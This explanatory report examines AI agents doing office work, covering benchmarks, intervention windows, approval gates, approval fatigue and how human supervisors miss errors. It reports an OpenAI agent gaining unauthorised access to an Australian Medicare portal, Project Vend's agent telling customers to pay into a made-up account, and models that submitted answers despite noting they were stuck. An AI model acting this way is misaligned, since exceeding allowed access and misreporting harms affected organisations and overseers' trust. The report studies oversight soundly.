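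Zapier's AutomationBench is the benchmark closest to the workflows that firms want to automate. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the benchmark gives the agent a small simulated company, with customer records, emails and spreadsheets, and a request that an operations worker might get. It grades the agent only on the data it leaves behind, not on what it says it has done. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists the top scores as 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2. Zapier sells automation software, so independent results would be welcome.

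| Test | Work | Standard | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects, mostly multimedia | As good as a professional's, judged by people | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Office tasks in 44 occupations | As good as a professional's, judged by experts | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | Meets a rubric, judged by AI | 30% (February 2026) |
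| MIT study | Text tasks from many occupations | Minimally sufficient, judged by workers | Above 70% (third quarter of 2025) |
| AutomationBench | Requests in a simulated company | Leaves the right data behind | 53.9% (November 2026) |
| Epoch's test | Tasks from Epoch's own staff | Share of rubric items met | 65% (October 2026) |

Giving partial credit can affect results even more than the choice of work. Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional tasks, reports both a partial-credit score and the share of tasks passed outright. In Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% with partial credit but passes only 45.9% of the 122 tasks. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5.5 on partial credit, 73.1% to 71.6%, but passes slightly fewer tasks.

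By the same compounding formula, an agent that meets each of 20 separate requirements 90% of the time earns 90% in partial credit but produces flawless work only 12% of the time. Partial credit is the more useful measure for a firm that wants drafts to edit, but a firm that wants to pay invoices without a clerk needs to know what share are entirely right.

Scores also depend on how difficult the tasks are. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested demanding work in fields such as chip design and finance, and the best model scored 12%. A firm can infer little from that result about how well agents would process routine invoices.

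Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index omit a basic part of office work, because the agent gets one set of instructions and cannot ask questions. A real client might have stopped an agent before it spent a day on the wrong design. But a real employee also has to remember company policies, other projects and what a manager said last month, and the tests include little of that. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even agents with very high scores would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

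### An agent that ran a shop

Those tests all end when the agent submits its work. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let an agent run a small business for weeks, so it had to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

In the spring of 2025, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices, ordered from suppliers and talked to customers through the office messaging system, while people moved the goods. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and told some of them to pay into an account it had made up.

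Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, with newer models and shops in New York and London as well. The agent now had better records of its stock, costs and customers, and a second agent acted as its chief executive. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic credited much of this to mundane rules, such as requiring the agent to check a product's price and delivery time before quoting either to a customer. The second agent helped less, since it ran on a similar model and also tended to be generous.

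Staff could still persuade the agents to do foolish things. The agents were ready to agree on a fixed price for a large quantity of onions months before delivery, until an employee pointed out that American law bans trading in onion futures. The second phase shows that an agent can make money from a simple business if people give it good tools and procedures. But people were still watching, and many of the customers worked for the company that made the agent. Nobody ran a comparison shop using the old model with the new tools, so it is also impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

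### Most jobs fail, but the rate is rising fast

The best agent tested on the Remote Labor Index succeeded on only 15.8% of the projects, even with a day to work on each, and Epoch would not have accepted anything its agents submitted. But the success rate on the index rose more than sixfold in about eight months, and the models behind the 15.8% are already out of date.

The rise is too recent to extrapolate with much confidence. Multiplying the rate by the same factor again would take it to almost 100% by spring 2027, which is hard to believe. If the *odds* of success rose by the same factor instead, the rate would reach about 58%. Both calculations use only two data points and treat better software and longer time limits as improvements in the models. The remaining projects may also be harder than those agents have already completed.

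Mertens and colleagues found slower progress, a gain of just over ten percentage points in five quarters. They call this a rising tide because models improved gradually across many tasks rather than suddenly mastering a few. If the trend continues, they expect models to complete most text tasks at a minimally sufficient level 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. A workflow of five such tasks would then succeed 53% to 86% of the time, assuming independent errors.

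Gradual improvement on individual steps can rapidly increase the share of whole jobs an agent finishes. If each job has 20 steps, an agent must get about 83% of steps right to finish 2.5% of jobs, and about 91% to finish 15.8%. If it then halved its error rate per step, it would finish about 40%. Results on the Remote Labor Index do not follow this formula closely, since job length seems to matter so little there. But when a job needs several skills, completion rates also hardly rise until the weakest skill is good enough, and then they rise quickly.

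This makes a low success rate weak evidence that an agent will stay bad at a job, but it doesn't give a firm a reason to hand over the job early. Whether a particular workflow contains a step the agent still can't complete matters more here than how much work AI can do on average, which is the question wage economists usually ask.

Those steps may get harder to identify. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, though he excludes most actual jobs. He still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but he writes that these gaps no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts and are harder to describe than before.

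## When a person must step in

Agents still fail in ways that are hard to predict, so a person has to catch their mistakes. How quickly that person must step in depends on whether the AI only gives advice or also acts.

Reviewing an assistant's drafts late wastes time, but when an agent acts on its own, the harm from a mistake can grow until a person steps in. Suppose an assistant drafts payments and a supervisor releases them. At two o'clock the assistant starts putting the wrong bank account on its drafts, and the supervisor doesn't look at them until five. She deletes three hours of useless drafts, and some suppliers get their money a day late. If an agent had been releasing the payments itself, it would have sent the firm's money to the wrong account for those three hours.

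This contrast holds only where waiting is safe, as it is for most invoices, which can wait a day. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on how banks might test their agents, give the example of software that declines suspicious card payments within milliseconds. If that software only advised a clerk, the thief would have left the shop before the clerk read the advice. Here a slow review does harm whatever the reviewer decides, which is a good reason to let the software act.

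### The intervention window

The supervisor of an agent can prevent lasting harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to stop < intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of an error and the point when its harm can no longer be undone. In that time, a supervisor has to notice the sign and understand what is wrong well enough to choose a response, while leaving any time needed to undo the harm.

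Suppose that at 14:00 a payables agent starts sending €12,000 an hour to the wrong account. The first detectable sign is an alert at 15:00. The bank can recall the payments until 17:00, which leaves two hours to act. After that, every payment is final, including any the agent has yet to make. One supervisor looks at the alert after 40 minutes and another after two hours. Each then needs 35 minutes to understand the problem and stop the agent.

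| | Responds in 40 minutes | Responds in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the alert | 15:40 | 17:00 |
| Stops the agent | 16:15 | 17:35 |
| Money misdirected by then | €27,000 | €43,000 |
| Time left to ask for a recall | 45 minutes | None |
| Loss | Nothing, if the bank recovers every payment | €43,000 |

The slower supervisor takes 80 minutes longer, and the agent sends another €16,000 in that time. But the firm loses €43,000, because the recall deadline passes for all the earlier payments too. Losses can therefore jump at the deadline. Cutting the response time from 40 minutes to 20 would leave the firm with €4,000 less to recall, whereas cutting it from two hours to 80 minutes could save nearly all the money.

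The firm could also lengthen the window by checking each payment against the supplier file. The alert might then come at 14:05, and even the slower supervisor would stop the agent at 16:40. A clearer alert would help her less. If it listed every wrong payment and cut the 35 minutes to ten, she would still stop the agent too late, at 17:10.

The condition conflicts with one of the main attractions of agents, that they work at night. If an alert comes at 02:00 and staff arrive at 08:30, even conscientious staff will take six and a half hours to notice it. The firm could pay somebody to be on call, or limit the agent's night work to tasks where mistakes can still be undone in the morning.

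### Approval before the agent acts

A person can step in before an agent acts, while it is acting or afterwards. In the first case, an approval gate holds the action until a manager approves it. The manager can take all afternoon to review the action without the agent causing harm in the meantime. However, every case has to wait, including those with nothing wrong, and a busy manager's queue can add days.

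The manager sees only the part of a proposal that the screen displays. A request to "pay the filter supplier $18,000" omits the bank account, the detail most likely to reveal a fraud. Hsu and colleagues therefore count an agent as working under approval only if the reviewer sees the specific resource that the action will affect. They also want evidence that reviewers consider the requests, since people who approve many harmless ones tend to stop reading them.

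A careful approval can still fail if something changes before the agent acts on it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that what an agent knows about a program may be incomplete or out of date. Suppose the manager approves the $18,000 payment at 11:00, somebody changes the account in the supplier file at 11:20, and at noon the agent pays the new account, which the manager never saw. The harness can prevent this by tying the approval to an exact amount and account number, and by requiring a new approval if either changes.

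Approval can also fail when several agents split the work. One agent might retrieve a supplier's details, another build the payment and a third submit it. A person who approves only the first step sees a harmless request to read a file, but Hsu and colleagues note that the agents together may take an action that no single agent has permission to take.

### Interruption while the agent works

An agent that works under supervision causes no delay as long as everything goes well. The supervisor can see the first effects of its actions, such as a payment that the bank has rejected, rather than just a proposal. But she has to meet the condition above, and the agent keeps acting until she does.

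A person supervising agents may not be able to check everything they do. If she needs 20 seconds for each payment, she can check 180 an hour. Twenty copies of an agent that each make one payment a minute produce 1,200 an hour, so she can check only 15% of them. Zhu and Cai warn that a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control. They also caution that an agent's time horizon does not show how long a firm can leave it alone, because the horizon measures how long tasks take a skilled person, not the agent.

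Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. To settle an invoice, an agent might send the transfer and then mark the invoice as paid. If the supervisor stops it between these steps, the invoice still looks open, and the clerk who takes over pays it a second time. If the agent instead marks the invoice first and the supervisor stops it before the transfer, the books show a payment that nobody made, and the firm finds out when the supplier complains.

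Database software avoids half-finished work by grouping linked changes into a transaction, which takes effect either as a whole or not at all. A firm can't do that when one change happens at its bank and another in a supplier's mailbox. It can instead give the supervisor two commands, one that stops the agent after the current invoice and one that stops it at once. The first is better for an agent that has become slow or erratic, and the second for one that is sending money to a thief. The agent's log should show which steps it completed, so that a person can reverse them or finish the rest.

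Before firms let an agent act without approval, Hsu and colleagues want them to show through tests that the system can reach a safe state. This includes halting dangerous actions, limiting the damage, preserving important data and rolling back changes. For a payables agent, the safe state might mean holding all new payments and keeping a list of the unfinished ones.

### Review after the agent has finished

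A reviewer who checks finished work has the most information, including the full record of what the agent did, the bank's confirmation and perhaps the supplier's reply. Her review doesn't delay the work, but by then some harm may be beyond repair.

Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions largely by how reversible they are. Drafts and recommendations are fully reversible. A firm can correct a note in its own records, but it will struggle to take back a message to a customer. Paying out money and filing a report with a regulator are irreversible. Hsu and colleagues class a trade within a cancellation period as partly reversible, and the payments in the worked example are similar until 17:00. The firm could have recovered them after a review at 16:00, but by the next morning a review would only have established how much it had lost.

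Late review also lets a mistake spread, because the agent and others keep using the wrong information. If an agent saves a wrong account number in the supplier file on Monday, every later payment to that supplier will go wrong. A reviewer who finds the first faulty payment on Friday has to trace all the others, including any that a clerk made from the same file.

### Who starts the intervention

In the worked example, a person learned from an alert that something was wrong. A firm can also rely on a person to notice a problem without an alert, on a fixed rule that stops the agent automatically, or on the agent to stop and ask a person.

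A person can react to things nobody foresaw. A clerk may know that a supplier closed last month, or find it odd that a firm in Ohio has a bank account in Cyprus. But she can only catch such problems if she is checking at the right time, and she is much slower than software.

A rule can detect a problem almost instantly and stop the agent before anyone understands what went wrong. Suppose the harness holds all payments once €10,000 in a day has gone to recently changed accounts. In the worked example, this rule would stop the agent at 14:50, ten minutes before the alert and more than two hours before the recall deadline. It would also stop the agent on a day when thirty suppliers had changed banks for good reasons. It would not stop the agent from paying the right accounts twice, because it wasn't written to check for that. Rules also go out of date, like the $50,000 threshold in the procedure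 that the firm in *TRACE* had forgotten to update.

An agent can raise a problem before it acts, even one that no rule covers. For example, it might ask why a supplier's new bank account is in a different country. To do this, it must recognise that it lacks information it can't find or safely guess.

### Whether agents ask for help in time

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They took tasks that leading models could usually do and removed or muddled three to five essential pieces of information in each. For example, one query had to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing said how short a quick stop was. The agent could question a simulated person, an AI model that supplied a missing fact when asked about it and otherwise answered "irrelevant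 question".

The researchers designed the tasks so that an agent could hardly ever succeed by guessing. They counted a task as solved if the agent got it right in at least one of three attempts. These were the results in April 2026:

| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, all information given | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
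| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The models could do the work but often didn't ask for what they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps in the database tasks and usually carried on from a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them, but sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

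An agent could easily find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also score the quality of its questions:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives a combined (F1) score of 14.5%. A firm would do the work faster by hand than with such an agent.

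The agents could not have asked all their questions at the start. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a task description without access to the database, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access, because most of them became visible only once it had begun to work. Similarly, a payables agent can't know that it will need to ask about a changed bank account until it opens the invoice, and by then it may already have written to the supplier. A firm therefore needs somebody who can answer questions while the work is under way.

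The software around the model also affects how often an agent asks questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) reports similar tests, run in May, of commercial coding agents, which rarely asked anything in their standard settings. Some of them discouraged questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code. Adding detailed instructions to ask and a tool for asking raised the success rate from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code, which tended to infer answers from the existing code instead. Forbidding such inferences helped Claude Code but did little for Codex. A firm that switches to another agent should therefore test whether its instructions to escalate still work.

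Models have since become much better at this. On Scale Labs' ranking, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7% in the autumn of 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. The best score in April had been 24.3%, apparently on the same measure, according to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. A training experiment had already suggested that such progress was possible. When researchers rewarded a small model for useful questions and penalised irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped it with software tasks, and vice versa.

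If the newer scores still allow three attempts, they overstate the agents' reliability in practice, because an agent paying an invoice gets only one. An agent that solves 79.7% of tasks within three attempts could succeed on a single attempt anywhere from 41% to about 80% of the time. The lower figure applies if every task is equally hard, and the higher one if the agent either always or never solves a given task.

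The test differs from office work in two other ways. Every task in it requires questions, while most invoices require none. An agent that handled 2,000 invoices a month and asked one needless question about a tenth of them would interrupt the staff 200 times a month. The simulated person also answers instantly, while a real manager may take a day. An agent that asks at the right time may therefore still have to wait, and the firm has to decide what the agent may do in the meantime.

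### Measuring the handover

When an agent asks for help, the case passes to someone who has not been following it. Hsu and colleagues consider this handover the main risk with agents that do a whole task and call a person only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard. They propose that banks measure the handover risk directly, and most of their measures correspond to a part of the intervention condition.

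*Trigger accuracy* is how reliably the agent asks in the right cases, which is close to what HiL-Bench tests. *Time to acknowledgment* runs until a person responds, and *time to competent control* runs until that person can manage the situation. In the worked example, the faster supervisor acknowledges the alert after 40 minutes but has control only after 75. A firm that recorded only the acknowledgment would think it had responded almost twice as fast as it did.

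The other measures are what information the agent passes on, whether it preserves the state of the work, and what it does during the delay. The first two largely determine how long the supervisor needs to understand the problem. She will need less than 35 minutes if the agent gives her a list of payments with the old and new account numbers, and more if she has to reconstruct them from the bank statement. The third affects how much harm builds up in the meantime. The agent sent another €15,000 between the alert and 16:15. If it had paused payments at the alert, it would not have sent that money, and the slower supervisor would have had less to recover but would still have missed the deadline.

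These are proposals in a draft that the researchers have circulated for comment, so firms can't yet use them to estimate how long a typical handover takes. The draft concludes that an agent that acts without approval, but within limits enforced by software and with a tested safe state, may be safer than one that depends on a person who responds too late. Some managers will find this uncomfortable, but it seems right, because having a person available adds safety only if that person can respond in time.

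### Knight Capital

In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital failed to stop its faulty trading software in time. The software was a conventional program that followed fixed instructions, but it traded without waiting for human approval, so its supervisors faced the same problem as people supervising an AI agent. The most detailed account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

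In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When trading opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the new orders activated the old code. It no longer tracked how many shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled. It made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

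The first detectable sign had come at 8:01, when a Knight system began sending a group of staff emails that named the faulty code. It sent 97 of them before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had understood the first one would have had 89 minutes to fix the server before it made any wrong trades.

Senior staff noticed soon after the market opened that something was wrong. They saw a large position building up in an account that held shares from several sources, so it was hard to tell where the new shares came from. The monitoring program depended on people to watch it. It gave no automatic warnings, did not show each account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Understanding the problem therefore took most of the time, and the orders continued while technicians looked for the cause.

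One attempted repair made things worse. Technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and those servers then began to run the old code too. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. With one, they could have stopped the system before working out what was wrong. Stopping first makes sense whenever it is safer than continuing, as it clearly was here, because the program had already filled its customers' orders. It is riskier when a halt would leave linked actions unfinished.

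A fixed rule could have stopped the orders sooner than any of Knight's staff. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The program built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, including both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At the average rate, it would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight knew how to build such a rule, since it had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but it had none where this error occurred.

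### The Australian Medicare portal

An agent's mistake can also affect an organisation that doesn't know the agent exists. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that documents the government later tabled in parliament show how long news of the breach took to arrive.

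| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it | 92 |

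The prime minister dated the access to 18 June, which is why press reports give 84 days between the access and the email.

More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI noticed the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. By then it was too late to interrupt the agent. The portal's owner had not detected the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is investigating why. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the inbox also attracted hoaxes. The agency saw the email about a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office a week after that.

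OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. If the agent had copied any, it would have been too late to undo the harm, because nobody can be certain that a medical history has been erased from a stranger's computer. An earlier email would not have changed that, though it would have let the agency start work on the flaw in its portal weeks sooner. To prevent this kind of harm, a person or a rule has to stop the agent before it acts. The firm that runs the agent has to arrange this, since the affected organisation can't supervise an agent it doesn't know about.

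## Why people supervising agents miss errors

A supervisor with the authority and time to stop an agent may still let an error through. She may approve a payment without reading the request, or read it carefully and see nothing wrong.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in "Ironies of Automation", a paper on industrial automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare cases it can't handle. Those cases are the hardest, and people are less prepared for them because they no longer get practice from the routine work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents.

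A clerk who handles 2,000 invoices a month learns what each supplier usually charges and what its paperwork looks like. If an agent takes over 1,900 of them, she sees only the 100 that went wrong. Over a year, she misses 22,800 ordinary invoices that she could have compared with a forged one. A clerk hired after the agent arrived never learned what each supplier's ordinary invoices look like.

Skills like hers probably take months to fade. Attention can fail within an afternoon.

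### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both call it a core vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the most direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

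The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, though it may also reflect that people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83% approved the command near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from earlier work, or cared less because the code was not theirs. The experiment supported a change Anthropic was making to its product, which now sends most of these requests to an automated check.

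In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is little evidence of careless review, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% were bad. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they are clearly willing to say no, though they may simply find more to disagree with in a plan.

Many people stop reading approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Because the paper looks only at cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval ends badly.

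### Trusting work that looks right

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. They are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. Most research on these biases is about older decision aids and AI that only gives advice.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked for something similar by having 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and remained highly confident that the code was fine.

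Some of those who missed the defect ran general checks that could not have exposed it, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Similarly, a payables clerk could miss a wrong bank account while confirming that the supplier is approved and the total matches the order, and a log of her clicks would still look like careful review.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One had checked the system's work at first but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. If people rely on visible failures to remind them to check, they will check less often when an agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, even if it still makes subtle ones.

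Checking less is sometimes a sensible use of time. Suppose an agent gets one invoice in 200 wrong and a thorough check takes five minutes. The clerk then spends nearly 17 hours, or $500 at $30 an hour, for each error she finds. That is worth spending if a typical error costs $18,000, but not if it costs $100. Several interviewees said they checked less when little was at stake. Others said they had not noticed at the time that they had stopped checking.

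### Losing track of the situation

People who do a job by hand know what has just happened and what should come next, but they may not know this when they watch a machine do it. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and in 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described its loss under automation as the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people supervise an agent on manipulative websites. They built 16 sites resembling well-known shops, social networks and video services, each with one trick, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight done by Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. In the oversight tasks, participants watched a recording that they could pause or skip, and letting it play counted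 as approval.

When Operator worked alone, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table separates the two groups and shows a simple average for the 11.

| Trick | People who avoided it alone | People who avoided it while overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
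| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| The other 11, on average | 90% | 98% |

Across all 16 tricks, the average rose from 72% to 85%. The paper claims an improvement on 14, but its figures show improvement on ten, decline on two, and no change on the other four, which everybody avoided either way.

Operator could avoid 11 of the 16 tricks unaided, so people had little to add by watching. On the other five, they did better with Operator than alone but still fell for nearly half. Much of their success came from stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them from tricks they hadn't noticed. They lost nothing by stopping because they didn't need the purchase, but a firm that stopped its agent as readily would finish less work.

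Participants noticed less manipulation when they supervised the agent. They reported seeing none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked and ignored the rest of the page. One later went back to the site, saw that the agent had chosen a smaller pack of rubbish bags, and said they would not have bought it.

The experiment was small, with about 11 people behind each percentage, and participants could not take over from the agent, which a real supervisor might do. OpenAI's agents and their competitors have improved since then. But people whose attention follows the agent would have difficulty noticing what it overlooked, even with a better agent.

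### More than a person can read

Operator showed its plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the panels and often missing actions as they did so, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

Agents used in business produce far more than that. Mitchell and colleagues list the agent's reasoning, the tools it picks, the details it passes to them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other software. Suppose a payables agent leaves 400 words of this for each invoice. At 2,000 invoices a month, that is 800,000 words, which would take a person reading 240 words a minute about 56 hours. The firm in the earlier example hoped to spend only 65 hours a month on all its invoices.

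People therefore take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Supervising an agent requires shortcuts like these, and they usually work. They fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the problem, which is when the firm most needs a supervisor.

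### Losing the skill

The evidence that supervisors lose skill comes mostly from studies of other kinds of AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study at several medical centres that raised concern about doctors' skills after they used AI in colonoscopies. This AI advises a doctor who still holds the instrument, so a supervisor who only watches an agent might lose more skill. But an observational study can't rule out other causes of a decline.

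Another cited experiment found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. We would expect the brain to do less when a machine is helping, and measuring brain activity doesn't directly test whether people can still write.

The evidence that agents erode people's skills comes mainly from personal accounts. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". This is plausible, but the developers in METR's study misjudged even their own speed, so self-assessments of skill deserve some caution.

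### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, combine these effects into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising agents wears away the attention, judgment and expertise it requires, and that current products make this worse. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, developers train new models on those approvals, and the models learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

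The parts of this argument have very different support.

| Claim | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls with repeated requests | Anthropic's experiment with planted commands | Doctors who receive repeated computer alerts |
| People accept flawed work that looks right | Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment | Chatbot users who take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy |
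| Supervisors lose track of the situation | Tang and colleagues' website experiment | Research on automated control since the 1990s |
| Expertise fades over months | Users' own accounts | Colonoscopy |
| Poor approvals train worse agents | None that Mitchell and colleagues cite | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

The direct evidence that people supervise agents badly comes from single sessions. The word "degrades" implies lasting damage, which Mitchell and colleagues infer by analogy with other automation. The analogy is fairly close, so they may well be right. But the studies don't separate the effect of supervising from the effect of no longer doing the work. An editor who corrects other people's prose all day does not obviously become a worse writer, and a clerk who carefully investigated the agent's payments might keep her skills.

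A firm could test this over a year. It would randomly assign some clerks to approve the agent's payments, some to approve them and also process a share of invoices by hand, and some to work without the agent. At the end, all the clerks would check the same invoices for errors, without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to think supervising agents is harder, but they don't show that people fail to improve with experience.

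### How experienced users supervise

Some evidence suggests that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

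Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

The numbers fit that account, but interruptions would rise with experience even if new and experienced users were equally attentive. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it when the agent asks for approval, while an experienced user who has switched off those requests can object only by interrupting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who distrust the agent may give up before they reach 750 sessions.

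Interruptions are also not always corrections. According to Claude's own classification, people interrupted in 32% of cases to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic did not measure how many errors the interruptions caught or how many passed without an interruption.

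The two Anthropic studies are therefore compatible. The planted commands show that people are poor at approving actions one at a time, which experienced users increasingly avoid doing. To test whether stepping in selectively works better, researchers would have to plant errors in sessions that run without approval requests and count how many users stop the agent in time.

Supervision may work less well outside programming, because a clerk can't check whether an account is genuine by making a payment, the way a developer can check code by running it. On the Anthropic service that businesses build into their own software, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to see.

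### Fewer and better-chosen requests

If repeated requests exhaust people, an obvious remedy is to send fewer. The number of errors a reviewer catches is:

errors caught = harmful actions × share sent to the reviewer × share of those she stops

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them harmful. If a supervisor receives all 500 and stops a tenth of the harmful ones, she catches one. If software sends her only 20 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and she stops 70% of those eight, she catches five or six. But if the 20 include only one harmful action, she can catch at most one, which is no better than receiving all 500.

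*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires with each request. In the model, the safest policy is to send the reviewer only some of the agent's actions. The study included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many actions real staff should review.

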